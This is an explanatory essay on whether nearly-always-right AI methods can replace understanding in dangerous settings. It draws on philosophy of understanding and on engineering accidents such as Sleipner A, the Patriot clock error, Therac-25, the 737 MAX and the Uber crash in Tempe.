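# Whether approximate AI solutions can safely replace understanding where failure is dangerous

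## What counts as good enough, as understanding and as high stakes

An approximate solution is a method whose answers are close enough to right in most cases, with no guarantee for every case. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) is approximate in this sense. Engineers train a system on many examples until it usually answers new ones well, but nobody writes down why any particular answer is right, and for the larger systems nobody could. That is plainly fine for drafting an email, but much less obviously so in medicine, transport, weather warning or structural engineering, where a wrong answer can kill. In those fields, the question is whether a method that is nearly always right can replace understanding why its answers are right.

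Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, raised this worry in a public lecture in London on 18 February 2026, titled "This is not the AI we were promised". According to the Royal Society's announcement, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), systems like ChatGPT are remarkable but "simply don't know, and can't tell, what is true and what isn't". They also contradict themselves and cannot recognise the limits of their knowledge. His college's report, Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), describes how he contrasted large language models with what he called "algorithmic intelligence". Large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, work mainly by matching patterns in vast amounts of data. In algorithmic intelligence, a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. He insisted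 that he was not attacking AI.

Wooldridge did warn in the same lecture that a high-stakes failure could permanently damage public trust in AI, according to *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), an item from RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. His examples were a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He predicts that such a failure will happen because companies are rushing their products to market. RNZ reports no date or probability, so the prediction is hard to check. The airline example is at least as much about attackers as about approximate answers. The vehicle example is more relevant, because an update can pass its tests, go out overnight to a whole fleet, and then be wrong in the same way in every car, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of one another. Better models may well remove many of the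 failures Wooldridge listed, but that would not show the systems were safe if nobody could say beforehand where the remaining failures were.

### Approximation with and without a bound

Science and engineering depend on approximations, so approximation cannot be a problem in itself. Astronomers calculating a planet's motion may treat it as a point with mass but no size. A review of *True Enough*, a 2017 book by the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses this example to explain her view that a false statement can be perfectly acceptable, depending on the answer to "true enough for what?" Treating a planet as a point is accurate enough for calculating its orbit but not for landing a probe on it.

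When an approximation is good enough, it is usually because somebody knows how wrong it can get. Engineers who work out how a pendulum or a crane load swings often replace the sine of an angle θ (in radians) with θ itself. The error is never more than θ³/6. For angles up to 0.1 radian, about 6 degrees, the error is less than 0.0002, or under 0.2% of the true value. At 1 radian, about 57 degrees, it is nearly 19%. This is a bounded approximation, which means that someone can state the largest possible error over a stated range of conditions. The range matters because accidents have happened when engineers relied on a bound outside the conditions it covered.

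Engineers allow for known errors with a safety factor, which is the ratio between the load at which a part fails and the largest load its designers expect in service. Airworthiness rules for large passenger aircraft generally set it at 1.5. Suppose that a part's real strength is at least 90% of the calculated strength S, and that the real load is at most 20% above the estimated load L. The part survives the worst combination if 0.9 × S is at least 1.2 × L, so S must be at least 1.33 times L. A factor of 1.5 covers these errors and leaves some margin for errors nobody anticipated.

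This arithmetic has no obvious counterpart for a system that labels a scan "benign" or "malignant", because a label can't be made 50% stronger. The closest equivalent is to require more confidence before acting on the label, for example by accepting "benign" only when the system gives it a probability of at least 99.9%. That helps if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but its calibration is itself in doubt on unusual cases. A high test score doesn't solve the problem either, because it is an average over the cases someone happened to test and doesn't limit how bad the worst answer can be.

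The distinction between bounded and unbounded does not neatly separate old engineering from new AI, though. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that researchers have certified some neural networks (the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI) against all changes to an input below a given size, and have proved safety conditions for some machines controlled by a network. These methods are hard to scale to modern designs, or they need someone to specify exactly what counts as correct, which is easy for "keep the temperature below 90 degrees" but which nobody knows how to do for "give sound medical advice".

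### What it is to understand something

Elgin distinguishes understanding from having only true beliefs. In 2017 she defined it, to a first approximation, as a commitment to "a comprehensive, systematically linked body of information" that rests on fact, responds to reasons and evidence, and lets its holder draw non-trivial inferences, argue and perhaps act. A student who has memorised a chemistry textbook has the information but may be unable to connect it or use it.

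*Models in Scientific Understanding*, a later abstract by Elgin, adds that understanding is "non-factive", by which she means that some of what goes into it may be false. She calls models "felicitous falsehoods". The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, ignores the real shape of molecules but still correctly predicts, over a wide range, how heating a tank changes the pressure inside. An engineer who understands gases also knows that the law is inaccurate at high pressure and low temperature, and can say so before anyone builds the tank. So a good deal of understanding consists of approximations together with a grasp of where they become inaccurate.

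Philosophers disagree about what a person grasps when they understand something. According to one family of answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), they grasp how some things depend on others, as effects depend on causes. Someone can know that it is raining by looking out of the window without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Robert Nozick, whom the entry quotes, held that to understand a thing is to place it among the things that could have happened instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why one thing happened, such as why a house burnt down, from understanding a whole subject. Safety mostly needs the second, because the next failure will happen in different circumstances.

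Understanding here therefore means a grasp of what depends on what in a subject, which lets its holder say what would happen if conditions changed. This is a thinner notion than Elgin's, but an examiner can test for it by changing a condition and asking what would happen. It also leaves out the feeling of having understood, which the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have that feeling.

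People often do things well without understanding them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and applied the phrase to both evolved creatures and computing machines. A home cook, for example, can make excellent cakes by following a recipe exactly, without knowing what baking powder does. But if she moves to a town at 2,500 metres, her cakes will rise too fast and collapse, because the lower air pressure lets the gas in the batter expand further. A cook who understood leavening would cut the baking powder before the first attempt. The cook who only has the recipe finds out after a cake fails, which is acceptable because a ruined cake does little harm.

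Eminent people contradict each other on whether any AI system understands its task, and Nguyen traces much of the disagreement to different criteria for understanding. Behaviourists look for competent performance. Others require the right kind of internal states, perhaps including a world model, which represents how an environment changes in response to actions and can be used to predict outcomes. Still others hold that words and symbols mean nothing without some connection to perception and action. The working sense of understanding requires correct answers about changed conditions. It leaves open what internal processes are needed to produce them and whether a reliable system needs understanding at all, which philosophers dispute.

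### The system and the people who answer for it

Whether a system understands its subject is a separate question from whether the people answerable for the system understand it. The controller of a lift understands nothing about lifts or passengers, but the engineers who built it can say what it will do in every state it can reach. For all anyone knows, a large neural network could have a decent internal picture of its subject even though its makers cannot say how it arrives at an answer or what would make it arrive at a different one.

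For the second kind of understanding, AI is unusual among technologies. In aeronautics, as Nguyen describes it, careful testing confirms that a machine stays within limits that theory has already set. In medicine, testing supports treatments whose workings doctors only partly understand. With AI, existing theory often neither limits nor predicts the ways a system can fail, and testing takes the place of prior understanding. This description of the field does not show that testing is a bad substitute, though Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, also gives reasons to be uneasy about the practice.

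The people in charge cannot grasp everything, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) do not require them to in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which builds on Elgin's definition. They focus on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system. Now an AI tool can produce a coherent-looking document that no human being has thought through, while managers press for speed. They therefore want the person who signs the safety case to go through it and mark each part as either direct grasp, meaning she can reconstruct and defend it herself, or warranted deference, meaning she relies on someone else and can say why that reliance is justified.

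For each thing she does not understand, she must also record whether her decision depends on it. If she needs only the result of a test, she can leave its inner workings to others. If the decision depends on an assumption she only partly understands, she must resolve it, find someone whose understanding she has reason to trust, or not decide. One ability she must show is predicting how the case would change if the system were put to a different use, which is the same what-if test as before, now given to a person. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, one of them a fictional robotics company. They devised the tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is too early to know whether the method can distinguish real understanding from a good performance.

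### Where a system works, and what happens when it fails

The operating domain of a system is the range of conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. For the sine approximation, it is angles up to 0.1 radian. For a driverless car, it might be certain streets, below a certain speed, without snow. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is now used, as when the cook moved to the mountains.

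People often can't see where a learned system's operating domain ends. In a study Nguyen cites, image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The classifiers had relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A person describing the operating domain would probably have said "photographs of cows" without thinking to add "on grass". According to Nguyen, there is no generally reliable way to tell when an input lies outside what a network's training covered. Researchers can also often make a classifier confidently wrong by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, even though the altered image is still inside the domain by any ordinary description.

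A high-stakes setting is one in which a single failure can cause death or other severe, irreversible harm. The stakes depend on how a system is used, so the same language model may write a birthday poem and suggest a drug dose, but only the second use is high-stakes. What counts as good enough also depends on the setting. A film recommender that is right 99% of the time would be excellent, but an airport with 1,000 departures a day and a 99% success rate would have ten crashes daily. Barrett and colleagues say that going from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation requires a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

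### Two systems that are right 99% of the time

Two systems with the same success rate can do very different amounts of harm. In an invented example, 10,000 people come to hospitals with a headache, and 100 of them have a bleed in the brain. Each system decides who gets a scan. A needless scan counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed as 10,000.

System A makes mistakes at random, on 1% of patients. On average, it sends 99 healthy people for a scan they did not need and misses one bleed, for a total of 99 + 10,000 = 10,099 units of harm, or about 1 per patient. System B sends every patient home, which requires no knowledge of headaches. It is right about all 9,900 healthy people but misses all 100 bleeds, for a total of 1,000,000 units, or 100 per patient. Both systems are right 99% of the time, but B does about 99 times as much harm.

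In symbols, let e be the chance that the system errs on a given case and h the harm that an error there would do. Then

expected harm per case = average(e) × average(h) + covariance(e, h)

where the covariance measures how far errors and harm go together. In the example, the first term is 0.01 × 100.99, or about 1, for both systems. The covariance is zero for A and about 99 for B. An accuracy figure supplies average(e) and says nothing at all about the covariance. And there is some reason to expect the covariance to be positive in practice, because dangerous cases are often rare ones, and a system that learns from examples has had the fewest chances to learn those.

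A hospital would catch System B quickly, since doctors know that bleeds are the cases to worry about and would count them separately. The problem is harder when nobody knows beforehand which cases are dangerous, and no single kind of evidence solves it. A track record consists of real outcomes, but it has to be very long to include rare disasters, and it only describes past conditions. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but the real system may not meet them. Experimenters can change the test conditions and see what breaks, but only in the ways they think of. Accident investigators learn about failures nobody anticipated, though too late to help the people involved. Comparisons between physics-based and learned weather forecasts are unusually informative because both can be checked against the actual weather every day. The harm an error causes also depends on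 whether human supervisors notice it and on the separate checks and limits that engineers put around a system they do not fully understand.

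## Engineering accidents in which an approximation was trusted too far

Long before machine learning, engineers relied on methods that are nearly always right, and investigators have studied some of the resulting accidents in great detail. In each of the five cases below, people trusted a calculation, a piece of software or an assumption that had worked before, in conditions where it no longer did. Only the last, the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, involved machine learning. The other four are still useful because people wrote all the equations and code involved, so investigators could determine fairly precisely what had gone wrong.

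### Sleipner A, 1991

Norwegian Contractors built the 110-metre-high concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform for Statoil, the state oil company. On 23 August 1991, the crew were lowering the floating base in a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall gave way. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank in about 18 minutes. All 22 people on board got off unhurt, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, but the loss came to about $700 million.

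The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps where the cells met, called tricells, were open to the sea at the top and filled with water as the base went down. This water pressed outwards on the tricell walls, producing a shear force, which tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. A designer has to know how large this force is and put in enough steel to resist it.

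Norwegian Contractors calculated the forces by the finite element method, which treats continuous concrete as separate blocks, works out the forces at the corners of each block and interpolates between them. The approximation is good if the blocks suit the structure, but choosing them takes judgement. Wackers notes in *Resonating Cultures* (2004) that engineers already knew some shapes, such as very long blocks, could give inaccurate results. He reports that the calculated shear in the tricell walls was 43% too low. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, puts the shortfall at about 45%.

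NAFEMS re-analysed a simplified tricell, and its results suggest that using too few blocks in the model, which people often blame for the Sleipner A failure, may be only part of the cause. With large blocks, one standard way of reading the shear out of the model gave a force in the wrong direction on one side of the critical section. Even with the smallest blocks, readings taken at slightly different places differed by about 20% of the true value. But adding up the forces at the blocks' corners gave the right shear even in the crudest model. The re-analysis can't show which mistake the original team made.

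Nobody needed a computer to get the shear. If water presses with pressure p on a wall that spans a distance L between its supports, the supports must carry p × L for each metre of the wall's height, and by symmetry each carries half:

shear at each end = p × L / 2

The wall in NAFEMS's simplified version spans 5 metres. At a depth of 65 metres, roughly where the real wall failed, the water pressure is about 650,000 newtons per square metre. Each end therefore had to carry about 1.6 million newtons per metre of height, or the weight of about 165 tonnes. A model that underestimates this load by 45% gives about 90 tonnes.

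The real shear was about 1.8 times the calculated one, an error too large for a safety factor of 1.5 to absorb. The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the building-code rules they used put the wall's failure at 120 metres of water. The wall needed to hold to 105 metres, 1.5 times the planned 70. The designers couldn't thicken everything to be safe, because a base that is too heavy will not float.

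The method had worked before, and Sleipner A was the twelfth base of its type that the company had built, and a fairly small one. But Wackers describes several changes from its predecessors. The company did the overall force analysis itself for the first time, using a different software package, and made the walls thinner. The tricells had also changed. Water pressure had cracked their corners on Statfjord A, a 1970s platform, so engineers gave them a new shape and extra steel, which worked well on the Gullfaks platforms. However, the Gullfaks tricells had closed tops and pipework to control the pressure inside, while Sleipner A's had a hole 50 centimetres wide. The closed tops may therefore explain some of the success on Gullfaks.

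Engineers checked critical parts of the structure by hand, but they relied on the software to select those parts from several thousand places. The software underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, so it never selected them for checking. Expensive formal quality checks also missed the error. SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, blamed the analysis together with poorly anchored steel in the critical zone.

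Gas deliveries were due in 1993 and there was no time to repair the software, so engineers designed the replacement Sleipner structure with the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. They had finished the design and most of the building work before the new computer results arrived. The conference paper *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) calls for teaching to put renewed emphasis on a basic understanding of structural mechanics.

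### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to shoot down such missiles did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a rounding error.

Once the Patriot's radar had detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only that region, the range gate. The prediction needed the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no end, just as one third has no end in decimals. It begins 0.000110011001100 and goes on repeating. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so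 it cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 of a second at every tick. After 100 hours:

100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. GAO calculated that a timing error of a third of a second moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a target travelling at about 2,000 metres a second.

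The prediction depends on the interval between two times, so if both are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors should almost cancel. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, explained in SIAM News in 1992 why they did not cancel. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not to others, so the two errors no longer matched.

The Patriot could tolerate its clock error in the conditions it was designed for. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour, and to move on after a few hours. After eight hours the clock was 0.0275 seconds slow, and an aircraft at that speed would have flown only about 18 metres in that time. In Saudi Arabia the targets flew more than twice as fast, and crews left their batteries switched on for days.

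The error grew at a steady rate, so it could have been bounded by limiting how long a battery ran. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which by simple proportion would take about 20 hours. Army officials did not use the data to work out this limit. They assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long, and on 21 February they sent a message warning users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

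The data came from Israel because American commanders had chosen not to attach recorders to their own batteries, fearing that the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. They therefore kept the system running without knowing how well it was working.

### The Therac-25, 1985–87

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six patients. There was never an official investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account, based on lawsuits, letters and government records.

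The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam with about 100 times as much current. The beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

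Operators at the cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, mostly gave X-ray treatments, so they sometimes typed "x" when they meant "e" for electrons and then went back to correct it. After the first entry, the program spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets. According to Leveson and Turner, if an operator made the correction during that time, one part of the program could move the turntable to suit the new entry while another kept the beam settings for the old one. The software did not check that the turntable position and beam settings matched.

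In March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a man who had been prescribed 180 rads a dose that later simulations put at between 16,500 and 25,000. The radiation overwhelmed the machine's detectors, so the screen showed too low a dose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. The man died five months later, and a second patient at Tyler died after the same fault recurred in April. Engineers at AECL, the manufacturer, had been unable to reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they found that it depended on how fast she typed.

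AECL had based the Therac-25's software on that of an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed some routines from another, the Therac-20. The fault had not hurt anybody on either machine. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, investigated why his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. The students' odd edits to their entries were triggering the same bug, but separate protective circuits on the Therac-20 stopped the beam from coming on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of that hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks for much of the protection.

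The approximation was to credit the software alone with a good record that it shared with the protective circuits. The circuits had been catching the bug for years, but a blown fuse looked like a nuisance, and nobody counted it as evidence about safety. Leveson and Turner make the general point that safety belongs to the system in which software runs and cannot be a property of the software itself. The closed tops of the Gullfaks tricells may have misled the engineers of Sleipner A in much the same way.

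AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out any errors remaining in the software, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the software was highly reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL confused this reliability with safety. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. AECL then added hardware, including a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. An engineer might have found the problem years earlier by running the old software with the Therac-20's protective circuits disconnected and no patient in the room.

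### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to raise the nose in some conditions. Its MCAS software counteracted this by moving the horizontal tail when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight and treated its reading as the true angle. The reading was correct on nearly every flight, but on the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in 2018 it was wrong by about 21 degrees.

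Boeing relied on a second approximation to cover failures of the first, assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and begin to correct it within a few seconds. The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) found that such assumptions followed industry guidelines but were incorrect. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that same year that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement without the false sensor reading that would cause it. On the accident flights, that reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and height, so the crews had to identify the tail problem among several alarms.

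The assumption had some support. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had evidence against it. In a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transport committee (2020).

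Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail each time it acted, from 0.6 degrees in an early version to 2.5 degrees, so that the system would work at low speeds. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. A judgement about what a crew could handle at 0.6 degrees does not automatically hold for repeated movements of 2.5 degrees. The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors, does nothing if they disagree too much, and acts only once for each episode.

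### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's report on the collision (2019) gives the software's output almost moment by moment.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 43 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then alternated between the two, and later labelled her a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the program discarded the record of where she had been, so it often treated her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds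 before impact.

Even then, the car did not brake. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had made the software wait one second before reacting to an emergency. They had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices contributing. Experiments on human supervision can test how far a person can serve as this kind of backup.

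The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People usually cross at crosswalks, but every driver in Tempe knew that there are exceptions. The assumption resembles the shortcut that led image classifiers to expect cows on grass, except that here people built it in. They could have listed situations such as a person with a bicycle in the middle of the road at night, and tested the software on them, without any great insight into neural networks.

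### What carries over to learned systems

The Tempe car used machine learning to interpret what its sensors detected, but some of its worst features were ordinary engineering decisions about what to do with the labels, such as discarding the history and waiting for a second. So even this case is not a clear example of a learned model failing because it lacked understanding. The published report gives the sequence of labels but doesn't explain why they kept changing. Such an explanation might be hard to find for a large network, whereas the Patriot's error can be traced to a few binary digits.

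The older systems understood nothing themselves, so they are evidence about the other question, whether the people responsible for a system understand it. In most cases, somebody had the relevant knowledge or could have acquired it in an afternoon. The Army had the Israeli data, and standard engineering textbooks covered statics. But the person making the decision lacked that understanding, which is the problem Barrett and colleagues want their written record of deference to expose.

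A learned model can inherit a misleading safety record, just as the Therac-25's software did. Suppose a hospital uses a model for years to suggest drug doses, with a pharmacist quietly correcting the bad ones, and then lets it order drugs directly. The low rate of harm in the earlier years was the combined result of the model and the pharmacist, so the useful number would be how often the pharmacist intervened. Leveson warned in *The Therac-25*, thirty years after the accidents, that hardware protection is not a permanent solution either, because software often controls the backups that remain.

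A hand calculation would have saved Sleipner A, but that method carries over less well to AI. An engineer can use statics to work out the shear in a wall on paper, independently of any finite element model, but a radiologist has no comparable calculation for what a scan shows. Independent checks are easier to find for tasks that obey known physical laws, such as weather forecasting.

### What accident reports leave out

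People write long reports about structures that fail, but rarely about those that don't. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 designs, engineers trust the computer for 900, and 9 of those fail. For the other 100, they also check the results by hand, and 1 fails. Somebody who reads only the ten accident reports will see that nine of the designs had no hand check and may conclude that hand checks prevent failures, but the failure rate is 1% in both groups. The five accidents above have the same defect as evidence, because nobody knows how many engineers skipped the same checks without an accident. Companies do report the miles driven by driverless cars, so statistics on failure-free use are possible there.

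Wackers rejects the accepted story of Sleipner A and claims that there was no error, at least none visible to the people doing the work. They applied approved methods, used judgement where the rules left room, and passed their quality checks. Investigators, who already knew which wall had failed, later recast a reasonable choice as a "fundamental" mistake. They had motives for finding one quickly, since Statoil needed a fault it could fix in order to rebuild, and a lawsuit over the loss concentrated blame on one company. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) was already reporting Statoil's verdict in October. Because nobody died, there was no public inquiry. Collins and Vecchio had been working for the firm that did the structural engineering.

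Wackers is right that it is much easier to check a wall after it has cracked. Collins and colleagues' model put the failure at 62 metres of water, close to the real 65, but they already knew the real depth when they ran it. Still, Wackers's own history of the platforms weakens the claim that nothing was visible beforehand. The cracks in Statfjord A had already shown that the tricell corners were a weak point, and a designer who removes the closed tops has a reason to check those corners again. It is fair to call this a missed check, though not negligence.

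Had the missing knowledge been used to correct its clock, the Patriot battery could have looked for the Scud in the right place, but it might still have failed to destroy it. Two months after its report on Dhahran, GAO told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that two principal documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70% of Scuds.

Well-understood designs also fail. In July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. In the original design, the same steel rods held up both walkways. A change during construction hung the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which roughly doubled the load on the connections at the upper walkway. The statics are simpler than those of Sleipner A, and the error did not come from a computer model. Engineers understood hanging loads, but nobody responsible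 for the building calculated the load on the changed connection.

### Perrow's system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a different explanation of such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents, however rare, are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A system accident happens when several small failures, each harmless by itself, combine in a way that nobody expected. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal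 to close. The operators reasonably concluded that the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling.

If Perrow is right, more understanding would not prevent every accident, because engineers might understand every component and still be unable to foresee how the components will interact. Adding safety devices does not always solve the problem either, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. His remedies are to simplify the system, build in slack or, in some cases, abandon the technology.

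Researchers who studied these accidents have taken up Perrow's idea. Leveson and Turner open their article by calling most accidents system accidents and warn that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. In a footnote, Wackers describes the hole, the crack and the leak in Sleipner A as a complex interaction of Perrow's kind. The Tempe crash may fit the idea best, because the changing labels, the discarded history, the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the distracted operator might each have been survivable alone. Uber had introduced the delay to make the car behave better, much as Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle better.

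The other cases fit Perrow's idea of a system accident less well. On two aircraft, a single false sensor reading set off MCAS, and a safety engineer doesn't need to foresee anything unusual to ask what happens when a sensor fails. The Patriot's clock error grew linearly. On Sleipner A, a calculation for one wall would have revealed the danger regardless of what else was interacting with it. Perrow distinguished system accidents from the much more common kind in which a component fails and the consequences are fairly predictable, so his theory need not cover these cases. But he placed whole industries on his two scales by his own judgement, and it is easy to call a system complex only after it has surprised someone.

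The Therac-20 also counts against the gloomier reading of his theory. Its protective circuits were additional parts, yet they stopped a fault that nobody had foreseen and that later took months to trace. They could do this because they were separate from the software and had a simple job. Their designers didn't need to know about the bug, only that the beam must not come on when the machine was in the wrong state.

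## Philosophical arguments over whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers think people may rely on an AI system if they have good evidence that it works, and that knowing why it works is welcome but not required. The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine is a similar case, because its protective circuits kept patients safe from a bug that nobody had understood. Other philosophers reply that nobody can tell whether a system will work on a new case without asking, in some form, what it has understood.

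### The argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't demand explanations from AI that they lack for much of their own practice. He says people who demand them have in mind fields like structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to derive decisions from them. Medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still have no settled account of why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that where knowledge of causes is so patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. He concludes that hospitals will harm patients if they choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

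London supports this with examples of plausible theories that led to harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials disproved the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect them. More of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

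He doesn't think accuracy alone is enough. He argues that regulators should approve an AI system for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. He also thinks hospitals should test the system against existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards.

The history of aspirin supports London's argument less well than he suggests. Parents and doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that affects the brain and liver. Reported American cases peaked at 555 in 1980 and fell to fewer than 40 a year by the late 1980s, after doctors and the government began warning parents. Aspirin's excellent track record had hidden a lethal risk to one group of patients. The pharmacologist John Vane's 1971 explanation of how aspirin relieves pain had not revealed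 the danger either. Researchers found it by comparing how often children with the syndrome and similar children without it had taken aspirin.

Drugs also change less than software does. An aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, and human bodies change slowly, so the result of a good trial usually still holds ten years later. But a hospital can replace its scanners in a month, and a company can update its model overnight. London's audits would catch some of the resulting errors, but only after they had affected patients.

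### Reliability judged from outside

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a more detailed theory called computational reliabilism. It adapts the older idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an early version that Durán wrote with Nico Formanek, illustrates this with espresso. If a reliable machine made a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives no reason to expect another.

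Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They assume that nobody can follow the system's workings. If someone stopped it halfway through, nobody could say how it had reached that state or what it would do next. They argue that adding a second program to explain the first doesn't help much, because the second is also opaque and its tidy account of the first may be wrong. They also assume that people can establish reliability from outside by comparing results with known solutions and experiments, varying the model, and drawing on its history and expert judgement. They conclude that hospital staff may then believe a dose is right because a reliable system produced it.

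Durán and Jongsma's objection to programs that explain models proves less than they want. If such a program reports that a model relied on the colour of a mole, an experimenter can change the colour and see whether the diagnosis changes. They later count transparency among the signs of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

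They also distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both believe the system and both are putting safety first, so the system's reliability can't settle which of them is right.

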